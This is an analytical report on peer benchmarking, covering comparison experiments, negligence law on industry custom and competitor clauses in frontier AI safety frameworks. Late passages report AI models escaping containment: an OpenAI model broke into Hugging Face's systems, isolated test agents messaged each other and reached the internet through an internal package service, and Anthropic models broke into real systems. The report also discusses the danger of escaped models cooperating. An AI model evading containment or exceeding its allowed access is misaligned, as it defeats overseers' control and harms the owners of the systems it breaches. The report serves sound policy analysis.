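The pattern across firms fits this explanation. The reports had no effect on phishing at internet providers and web hosts, but some evidence suggests they reduced it at other firms. Comparison may therefore work best where fixing a problem also protects the organisation itself. The public ranking was meant to make up for the lack of this incentive, but for phishing it mostly didn't.

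### What each design told people

The experiments differ in the information they gave, who could see it, and whether it came with a judgement of good or bad.

| Study | Information shown | Public? | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues, no face | Own use and neighbourhood average | No | None | Heavy users cut back, light users used more |
| Schultz and colleagues, with face | Own use and neighbourhood average | No | Happy or sad face | Heavy users cut back, light users stayed about the same |
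| Allcott | Own use, neighbours' average and a more frugal benchmark | No | Words of approval and smiley faces | Heavy users cut back most, lightest users barely changed |
| Tang and colleagues | Ten worst senders in the country | Yes | Implied by the list | Less spam, mainly from heavy senders |
| He and colleagues | Own spam relative to industry peers | For some | Implied by the report | Less spam from large senders when reports came with publicity |
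| Zhuang and colleagues | Own spam and phishing figures, and rank | Yes | Implied by the ranking | Less spam, no clear change in phishing |

In every study, the worst performers improved on at least one measure. Better performers appeared to get worse only in the one design where people saw an average but no judgement of their performance, and regression to the mean may explain part of that decline. These results modestly support telling firms which direction is better, or showing them a level above the average, alongside the comparison.

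No study compared how similar organisations responded to being given an average, a rank or a list of the worst performers. Tang and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, in which some organisations would be listed alphabetically with only their spam volumes. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much ranking adds to the effect of publishing the numbers.

Good performers also have different reasons to relax in the cases of electricity and spam. A household that uses little electricity may be giving up some comfort, so learning that its neighbours use more can give it a welcome excuse to do the same. An organisation gains nothing from the spam itself, although it can save effort by being less careful. A company with costly safeguards is more like the frugal household, because it would save money and time by doing less.

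### What doesn't carry over to AI safety

These experiments measured quantities that researchers could count every month, and everyone involved could agree that less was better. AI safety has no agreed measure of this kind. The spam records were imperfect, but Tang and colleagues argued that rankings remained useful because any one record had the same biases for every network. A ranking of AI developers, like a maturity score, depends on how much weight its author gives to each part, such as protection against model theft or testing for dangerous abilities. A public scorecard therefore can't give AI companies feedback as plain as a spam count gives a network.

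Even a good measure may capture only part of the problem. Tang and colleagues warned that an organisation might stop its spam and ignore its other security weaknesses. An AI developer could likewise improve only the safeguards that a scorecard measures. Outsiders can at least check whether the volume of spam fell, but safeguards against rare disasters seldom produce a clear result.

The small number of AI companies is another obstacle. The Asian trial compared 1,130 firms, and its estimate of a 13% fall in spam was still so uncertain that the true effect could have been close to zero. Researchers couldn't learn much by randomly assigning the thirteen organisations with AI safety frameworks. If they published a ranking, the companies in the control group would also read it.

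## Industry custom in negligence law, from tugboats to medicine

Experiments on spam and electricity can show whether comparison changes what people do, but not how much care they ought to take. Courts decide that in negligence cases. Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in their industry does, and judges must decide how much weight to give that argument.

Negligence law requires reasonable care. In most cases, this means the care that a reasonable person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the defendant's place, and the jury decides what that is (Peizer, 1975, *Physicians and Surgeons*). Custom, the usual practice of a trade or profession, is normally strong evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. In a 1903 US Supreme Court case, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that the standard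 is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

Medicine has traditionally been an exception. Courts treated medical custom as the standard of care, so a doctor who did what other doctors did had almost always met it.

### Two tugs without working radios

The leading American case on custom arose from the loss of two barges in a storm. On 7 March 1928 the tugs T. J. Hooper and Montrose left the Virginia coast for New York and New England, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March, after their crews had got off safely.

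Four other tugs had set out at about the same time with similar tows, and all four had taken shelter at the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their captains testified that they had heard radio reports of rising easterly winds. The government broadcast forecasts twice a day from Arlington, Virginia, but the captains of the Hooper and the Montrose heard none of them. Each had his own radio on board, one of them home-made, but neither worked properly. The captain of the Montrose admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports. The owner of the two tugs argued that it had no duty to provide a radio, and no statute required one on tugs of this kind.

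Coxe, the trial judge in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, decided the matter largely by custom. He found that the weather itself had not called for stopping at the breakwater, and that none of the four other tugs would have stopped there without the radio reports. The case against the tugs therefore depended on whether their owner should have supplied working radios. A captain testifying for the tugs' side said that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. Coxe concluded that the use of radio was so widespread "as to amount almost to a universal practice", and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply it.

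The owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, wrote that coastwise carriers had no general custom of equipping their tugs with radios. Only one company did so, and the rest at most relied on their crews. Yet a suitable set cost little, was fairly reliable if maintained, and gave captains warnings they could not get otherwise. Tugs needed those warnings more than most vessels because a tug pulling a half-mile string of heavy barges can hardly manoeuvre.

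The remaining question was whether the owner could defend itself by pointing out that the trade hadn't generally adopted radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But a whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", in which case common practice falls short of what a careful owner would do. He concluded that a trade can't set its own test, and that some precautions are so important that a firm has no excuse for omitting them even if everyone else omits them.

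The tugs' owner didn't bear the whole loss, because the barges were also unfit for the voyage. One had been taking on at least a foot of water a day before it left, although the barge owner's own expert witness put the limit at five inches. The courts held the tugs and barges jointly liable for the coal, and the barge owner recovered only half the value of its barges.

### Whether radios were already customary

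Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, objected that the trial record showed radios were already customary. If he is right, the defendant in the best-known case rejecting custom had failed to follow it, and Hand did not need to set a stricter standard than the trade's.

The trial opinion gives Epstein considerable support. At least five of the six tugs that made the trip had a radio on board, and three captains used theirs to get the forecast. The 90% figure came from a witness for the tugs' side, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Still, it was one captain's estimate, and the evidence about who owned the radios was confused. Coxe reported that the captain's company had supplied radios to all its seagoing tugs, but also that the radio on the captain's own tug was his personal property.

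The two judges were also describing different practices. Nearly every tug may have had a radio even though hardly any owner supplied one. The Hooper and the Montrose fell below common practice among tugs because their radios didn't work, but their owner was doing what most owners did. The result of peer benchmarking can therefore depend on how the practice is described as well as on which firms are in the reference group.

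Hand's ruling was narrower than his famous remarks. He found that some tugs had radio receivers and some didn't, so there was "no custom at all", and a court could say that the more careful owners were right. He didn't need to decide what to do if the whole trade had agreed to do without them. An 1843 case, which Hand cited in a later opinion, is a better example of a court rejecting an established custom. A schooner broke loose in a gale in Provincetown Harbor and ran down another ship. The judge held the schooner liable because its owners had left nobody on board, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in the harbour.

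### Hand's formula

If courts don't have to accept custom, they need another way to decide which precautions a firm should have taken. Hand (1947) offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about another barge. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York's harbour checked and adjusted the lines that held a group of barges to a pier. Soon afterwards six barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat, but nobody knew that it was leaking. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

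Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame because the bargee was away. He reviewed about a century of similar cases, found no general rule in them, and proposed that an owner's duty depends on three things. They are the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

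B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures for any of the three. He reasoned that an accident was more likely in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, but he also noted that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. He held that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours unless there was a good excuse, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

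Even here Hand left some room for custom. He didn't decide whether a bargee had to be on board at night, and wrote that if harbour custom didn't require it, custom should perhaps control.

Suppose a company can spend $100,000 on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, five times the cost of the precaution, so under the formula the company should take the precaution even if none of its competitors does. If the precaution removes only part of the risk, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability. The table shows how the result changes with the cost of the precaution and the amount of risk it removes.

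| Precaution | Cost (B) | Fall in probability (P) | Loss (L) | P × L | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | $100,000 | 1 percentage point | $50 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Cheap but weak | $100,000 | 0.1 percentage points | $50 million | $50,000 | No |
| Effective but expensive | $1.2 million | 2 percentage points | $50 million | $1 million | No |

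The last row shows that reasonable care isn't an absolute standard either, so a practice can be legally reasonable without being adequate. If the company faces a 3% chance of the loss, takes the first precaution and skips the third, it has done what the formula requires, but a 2% chance of losing $50 million remains. An absolute standard that capped the risk at 0.1% would require the company to do more or give up the activity.

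The formula also requires a fairly good estimate of the probability. In the first row, the precaution is worth its cost if it removes more than a 0.2% chance of the loss. If expert estimates of that chance range from 0.05% to 2%, the expected loss is between $25,000 and $1 million, and the formula gives no clear answer. Firms that can't estimate their own risk often look at their peers instead, and a court that can't estimate it has a similar reason to fall back on custom.

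### Why doctors could rely on custom

In malpractice cases, American courts traditionally required doctors to show only the skill and care ordinary in their profession. Peizer cites a 1945 case in Washington State in which a surgeon removed a patient's gall bladder by a recognised method. The patient suffered serious complications, but the court found that the surgeon hadn't been negligent.

Judges deferred to doctors in this way because they thought people without medical training usually couldn't evaluate a doctor's decisions. They also worried that jurors would judge a doctor unfairly after seeing a bad outcome.

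Peizer describes two main exceptions. A jury could reject the usual practice if medical experts testified that it was inadequate, or if the mistake was so obvious that recognising it took no expertise. For example, surgeons who left a sponge inside a patient might show that they customarily relied on nurses to count the sponges, but a jury could still find them negligent.

Many courts also limited which peers a doctor was compared with. Under the locality rule, rural doctors had to meet only the standard of doctors in the same or similar places, which protected many of them from comparison with better-equipped city doctors. Washington State abolished the rule in 1967.

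### A glaucoma test in Washington State

Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 because she was nearsighted, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She returned many times over the next nine years with problems they thought the lenses caused. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them tested her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which high pressure damages the optic nerve. He thought she had probably had it for at least ten years. By then she had lost nearly all of her peripheral vision and much of her central vision.

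Medical experts for both sides agreed that the profession didn't require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. The jury found for the doctors, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. But in *Helling v. Carey*, Hunter (1974) held for the Washington Supreme Court that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, so their liability was not a question for a jury. He quoted Hand's opinion on the tugs and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive. Unlike Hand, he was rejecting a practice the whole profession agreed on.

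The doctors based their defence on the rarity of the disease. One of them put the rate at no more than about one in 25,000 among people under 40. He put it at 2 to 3% among older people, which is at least 500 times as high. Hunter answered that the one young patient was entitled to the same protection as people over 40.

Hand's formula gives more weight to the disease's rarity. Suppose, for illustration, that testing one patient costs $10. Finding one case in 25,000 people would then cost $250,000, so the test would be worth giving if saving a young person's sight were worth more than that. This leaves out the cost of further tests for healthy patients with a high reading, and of retesting people as they grow older. The court might well have reached the same result by this method, but Hunter didn't attempt the calculation.

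Another judge on the court, Robert Utter, agreed that Helling should win but disliked the reasoning. The doctors had taken every precaution their profession usually prescribed, and he thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call their conduct unreasonable. In his view, the court was in effect imposing strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even when they are not at fault. He supported doing so because Helling was innocent and a simple test could have prevented the harm.

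### What the legislature and the court did next

Doctors asked the state legislature to reverse the decision. Under a law passed in 1975, a patient had to prove that the doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. A House committee's report on the original bill described its purpose as restoring the standard from before Helling's case. Peizer thought the law largely calmed the fears of doctors and their lawyers.

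In 1979, however, the Washington Supreme Court held that the law had not overruled the Helling decision. One reason was that the original bill had referred to the care that doctors "practiced", and legislators had changed the word to "possessed". The change matters because doctors may possess the skill to do better than they usually do.

A second law, from 1976, referred to the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" health care provider, where a committee's earlier draft had used "average". In *Harris v. Groth*, Utter (1983) relied on this change when he held that doctors in the state owed reasonable prudence, as other people do. The same judge had earlier doubted whether courts could call doctors unreasonable for following their profession, but he now wrote that what doctors actually do is only some evidence of what is prudent.

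The patient in that case still lost, because her lawyers had proposed a badly worded jury instruction. It didn't tell jurors to assume the skill and training of an eye doctor, and it let them speculate about tests that nobody had discussed. Under Utter's opinion, a jury in Washington could find that a whole profession had been too careless, but the patient would usually need expert testimony to show that the practice was imprudent. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 4.24 RCW* shows that the 1975 provision was still in the state's code in 2023.

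### From local to national custom

Many states dropped the locality rule at different times and began to judge doctors by national rather than local practice. This kept the standard relative but enlarged the reference group. Researchers can therefore study what happens when the law changes which peers doctors have to match.

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, compared how often doctors in each state used various treatments and diagnostic procedures with the national rates. He estimated that the gap shrank by 30 to 50% after a state adopted a national standard. Comparing states that changed their rule with states that didn't helps to separate the rule change's effect from national trends, such as doctors everywhere reading the same journals. It can't rule out other changes in the same states at about the same time.

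For example, suppose doctors nationwide perform an operation on 20 of every 1,000 patients, while the rate is 30 in one state and 10 in another. Cutting each state's gap from the national rate by 40% would reduce it from 10 to 6, leaving the states at 26 and 14.

The estimate of 30 to 50% is the reduction in the average gap between state and national rates, whether states started above or below the national rate. It doesn't show whether high-use states came down, low-use states went up, or both.

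The later study *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015) found the same kind of convergence in county surgery rates. The effect was stronger in rural counties, where the locality rule had given doctors the most protection. This makes it more likely that the change in the law caused the convergence, though again we can't tell from convergence alone which side moved.

Frakes found no associated change in patients' health. As in the five-firm example, practices can become more alike without improving on average. But unlike a higher safety score in that example, a higher treatment rate isn't always better. Patients' health in a state could improve if doctors performed fewer unnecessary operations or more necessary ones. The two effects could also cancel out, or be too small to show up in the health measures.

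Frakes and Jena (2015) used more precise clinical measures of treatment quality. Part of their study examined laws that cap the damages patients can receive. These caps reduce the penalty for malpractice without changing the standard of care. From the effects of these laws, they estimated that malpractice liability improves the quality of care only modestly. They suggest this may be because the law holds doctors to the customs of their own profession. Their results also give some reason to think doctors would respond more to a change in the standard itself.

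The convergence in treatment rates is strong evidence that people move towards their peers when the law requires it. Its relevance to voluntary benchmarking is less certain, because a company that falls behind its competitors doesn't necessarily face a lawsuit.

### The case for following custom

A custom may draw on the experience of thousands of practitioners, while a court usually sees one case, in which something has already gone wrong. A judge hearing the case of a patient who lost her sight may give too little weight to the 24,999 others who would have gained nothing from a test. Practitioners are also more likely to know about costs and side effects that neither side mentions at trial.

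Custom is also easier to identify in advance. A company can usually find out what its competitors do, but it can't be sure what probabilities a jury will later accept.

Another argument depends on who might be harmed. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) quotes Richard Posner, a judge who generally followed Hand's approach. In a 1993 case, Posner agreed that an industry shouldn't be able to defend itself by citing its own customs when it harms strangers, but he thought this was different when the victims had a contract with the industry or could have made one. Customers can pay more for a safer service or go elsewhere, which gives firms some reason to adopt precautions that are worth their cost.

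On that view, the tugs were a weak case for rejecting custom, because the owner of the lost barges had hired the tugs and could have asked for working radios. Posner's argument helps a defendant much less when its product can harm people who never chose to use it, as may happen in negligence claims against AI developers. He also assumes that customers can tell a safe service from a dangerous one. Helling could have paid for a pressure test, but she had no reason to know she needed it.

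### The case against

The quality of an industry custom depends on how firms decided to adopt it. A court that looks only at how many firms follow a practice can't tell whether they tested it themselves or joined an information cascade, in which firms copy earlier adopters.

A custom can also persist because the law protects it. Consider again the company that could spend $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, and suppose the whole loss would fall on other people. If courts treat custom as the standard and no competitor takes the precaution, the company would not be liable for the loss, so the precaution would cost it $100,000 and save it nothing. Its competitors face the same choice, so the custom persists. Under Hand's formula, skipping the precaution would expose the company to an expected $500,000 in damages, so it would save money by acting first.

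A standard based on custom can still improve safety by forcing the worst firms to catch up. In the five-firm example, this would work like the rule where only firms below the median move towards it. The firm at 90 could keep its better safeguards without legal penalty, but the law would give it no reason to do so.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that the effect on better firms can be worse than that. In their view, a court that relies on custom in effect "taxes innovators" and subsidises those who copy conventional technology, because people who depart from custom lose its protection even if the new approach is safer.

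Suppose the usual treatment for a disease injures 2% of patients and an otherwise identical new one injures 1%, and each injury costs $1 million. If following custom is a complete defence, doctors who use the old treatment pay nothing, although it causes an average of $20,000 of harm per patient. If courts also blame doctors for any injury from an unusual treatment, those who use the new one pay an average of $10,000 per patient, although it causes half as much harm. Real courts may be more lenient with innovators, but the new treatment is still the riskier choice for a doctor who worries about lawsuits.

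Relying on custom may discourage new safety methods that replace the usual ones more than it discourages extra precautions. A tug owner who adds a radio to the usual equipment still meets custom, so the radio is unlikely to make the owner liable. A doctor who replaces the usual treatment with a better one departs from custom and loses that protection if the patient is injured.

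## AI safety frameworks that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has them

Frontier developers decide for themselves in their safety frameworks how much their competitors' practice should count, although a court can decide that a company should have done more than its competitors did. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 had a competitor clause, which explicitly or implicitly ties a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

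The clearest of these clauses let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that the company's own safeguards then do little to reduce the world's total risk.

### How the baseline changes marginal risk

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. The baseline might be what people can do themselves, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

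Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with basic training had a 1% chance of making a biological weapon using the tools of 2021. Rivals' models have since raised that chance to 4%, and a company's new model would raise it to 5%. The company requires strong safeguards for any model that adds at least two percentage points. The new model needs them if the company measures from 2021, because it adds four points, but not if the company compares it with models already on the market, because it then adds only one.

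The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the same six companies, has described the trade-off between fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't reflect changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those changes, but many small increases in risk can then add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

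Some companies use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with competitors. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the test for whether a model helps novices make known biological weapons compares it with the tools available in 2021. The result helps determine whether the model needs safeguards. A later clause lets OpenAI weaken those safeguards because of what a competitor has done.

Other fields occasionally reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but that biosecurity research is strictly regulated. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

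### Anthropic's clauses from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, made an exception because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

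In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a broader clause, which it kept in the May 2025 version of its framework. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its required safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

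Anthropic changed its justification for when it could loosen its restrictions. In 2023, it would do so to help stop a dangerous competitor. From October 2024, it could do so because a competitor had already made the world so dangerous that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger hardly mattered.

The broader clause also set no limit on how far Anthropic's safeguards could fall. The Forum says Anthropic committed to keeping "more conservative safeguards" than the other developer, but the clause that Williams and colleagues quote contains no such promise. Anthropic's new policy, in place since February 2026, includes promises to match its competitors.

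### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's original 2023 framework had no clause allowing weaker safeguards if a competitor had them. The company added one in April 2025. It covers models that OpenAI rates High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat.

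If another developer has such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

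Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework split AI safety experts. The article described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Under the four conditions, the rival's release wouldn't be enough by itself.

Competitors' practice can also affect OpenAI's decisions when these conditions aren't met. Before a release, an internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework doesn't specify how much weight to give this. If the group decided that OpenAI needed fewer safeguards because other companies' were weak, OpenAI might never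 have to use the competitor clause or announce anything.

The same revision contains an example of peers raising a company's standards. OpenAI introduced written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and noted that this paralleled Anthropic's policy.

### The sentence Google DeepMind removed

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework didn't use competitors' models as a baseline. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition could have applied to almost everything in the document.

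Google DeepMind removed this provision from its framework in September 2025, but the new version still described certain safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also allowed the company to adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

The February version, which the Forum quotes, allowed security to be adjusted only if the other models were widely available and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under the September wording, it is enough that the other models are less well protected. Google DeepMind gave up a very general exception, but may have made it easier to lower security in particular.

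### Looser wording at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. The companies compare a model with what is already available when deciding whether it is dangerous enough to need special treatment, but none of the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from the frameworks mentions lowering safeguards in response to a competitor.

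Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two equally capable models were each enough for an attack, neither would meet the threshold, because the attack could happen with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

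Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon considers whether a model materially improves on public research or existing tools, such as internet search, but doesn't specify whether other AI models count.

This wording is vaguer than OpenAI's, but it could have a larger effect. To use OpenAI's clause, a company must first accept that its model is dangerous and then justify weaker safeguards. A company that makes the comparison with competitors before that point may conclude that its model isn't dangerous enough to need those safeguards, so it would never have to justify weakening them.

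Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it. Williams and colleagues point out that this might lead Meta to release a model with fewer safeguards, and that other companies could then cite that model as a reason to lower their own.

### Whether the clauses survive and whether anyone has used them

OpenAI has been changing its safety rules since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its new training practices.

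OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, covering safeguards during research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes these safeguards but doesn't mention any change to the competitor clause or present the document as a new Preparedness Framework. EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI had just rated a model High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity, so the framework's categories were still in use. The clause may well still be in force, but the planned rewrite makes its future uncertain. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may also have changed their wording since October 2025.

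Williams and colleagues give no example of a company lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. OpenAI's framework was tested in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections for the release, and mentions no reduction in response to competitors. This doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if a rival had already released an equally capable model with few safeguards.

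Outsiders might not learn that a company had used its clause to weaken safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, but the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contain no similar promise.

### The case for lowering safeguards

A safeguard reduces misuse only if it stops people who couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want AI to help them plan a serious attack. One company's model refuses, but a rival's equally capable model helps anyone who asks. If 98 of them would switch to the rival's model, the refusals stop only two people. Before the rival released its model, the same refusals might have stopped nearly all 100.

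Security against theft works in much the same way. A thief who can choose between two equally capable models will probably steal the less protected one, so guarding the other more heavily may achieve little. This is the best argument for Google DeepMind's view that the whole field needs to adopt certain safeguards.

Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate requests from scientists and security researchers. If such a safeguard no longer prevents much harm, the company could reduce risk more by spending the money on something else.

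A company that keeps costly safeguards may also lose customers and influence to a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks stated this concern explicitly. OpenAI has since argued in a post that a lab holding back on its own can fall behind its competitors, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

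Competition can sometimes favour the more careful company. Williams and colleagues note that being known for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff, and protect a company's reputation if something goes wrong. Strong safeguards may also make it easier to comply with future laws.

### Three judgements about a rival's model

Before relying on the argument for lowering its safeguards, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how strong the rival's safeguards are, and how lowering its own would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that all three are hard to judge.

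Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have only press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations, which could help.

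According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated its models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This was cautious, because a mistake would result in unnecessary safeguards. But if OpenAI wrongly made the same assumption about a rival's model, it would have a false reason to lower its own safeguards. The requirement to rigorously confirm a rival's capabilities protects against this mistake. Anthropic's clause offered less protection, because it could apply to a rival that was merely "on track" to pass a threshold.

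A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them all. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes a reliable comparison unlikely.

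The effect on total risk depends partly on how large an increase each company considers acceptable. Anthropic used the word "small" and OpenAI used "meaningfully", but neither gave a number.

If a company had a 90% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own safeguards, underrate its rival's and play down the effect of a change. Each of these errors makes lowering its safeguards look more reasonable.

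### When total risk would stay the same

Even if a company knew everything about its rival's model, lowering its own safeguards could increase total risk, depending on how the harm comes about.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for total risk to stay level. People who want to cause harm must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

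They question whether people would know about the rival's model or find it easy to switch. An attacker might try the most famous model without realising that a lesser-known one is more helpful. Running a downloadable model can also take computing power and skill that the attacker lacks. If 30 of the 100 attackers in the earlier example wouldn't switch for these reasons, the company's refusals would stop 30 people instead of two. The researchers also think using two models together would probably bring some extra benefit, because one may be good at a step where the other is weak.

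Accidents, by contrast, tend to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models, and a rival's weak safeguards don't protect the company's own users. Williams and colleagues' examples of accidents include bad health advice and help with suicide attempts.

Suppose a model with weak safeguards seriously harms ten users per million each year, and one with strong safeguards harms one per million. A rival with weak safeguards has 10 million users, and a company with strong ones has 90 million. Their models together harm 100 + 90 = 190 people a year. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 1,000.

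The competitive argument doesn't justify this decision. Even if the company kept its strong safeguards and lost every user to the rival, the total number of harmed users would be 1,000, the same as if it had lowered them. A partial reduction is easier to defend. If the company accepted five harmed users per million and kept all its users, the total would be 550. Keeping the strong safeguards would do more harm only if more than 40 million users left because of them. A company making this argument would therefore need evidence that it was about to lose a large share of its users.

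The case for lowering safeguards is weakest when the danger is that developers lose control of a model. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%.

If one company's safeguards had cut its model's chance to 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%. Those safeguards would remove nearly half the total risk even if the rival did nothing.

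The total would be lower than 1.99% if both models tended to fail in the same circumstances. But Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code and strategies, which could make the danger greater than the two risks added together.

In a July 2026 incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but they left messages for each other on an internal service meant for software packages and used the same service to reach the internet. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Weak containment at one company did not make containment at the other less useful.

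### How small increases add up

Suppose companies accept any change that adds no more than 5% to the prevailing level of risk. The first change takes the risk from 1 to 1.05 and the next takes it to 1.1025. After ten such changes it is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original level, although every decision followed the rule. Fifteen changes would more than double it. If companies had measured each change against the original level instead, the rule would have stopped the total at 1.05.

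Williams and colleagues compare this gradual decline to slowly heating water that a frog fails to notice. They also describe a faster decline, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and several others quickly follow to avoid falling behind. Both are predictions based on the companies' incentives, and the brief documents no case of either. Both seem more likely when no regulator tracks the cumulative effect.

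### Which competitor sets the level

The clauses differ in which competitors count and what the comparison can change.

| Company and version | What the comparison can change | Reference point | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required safeguards | A developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | A developer with a High or Critical model and weaker safeguards | Must stay more protective than that developer |
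| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the framework's protocols | Organisations across the field | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels | Equally capable public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | Anything else that would make the catastrophe possible | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as highly capable | Available tools, including open-weight models | None |
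| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches a threshold | Public research and existing tools | None |

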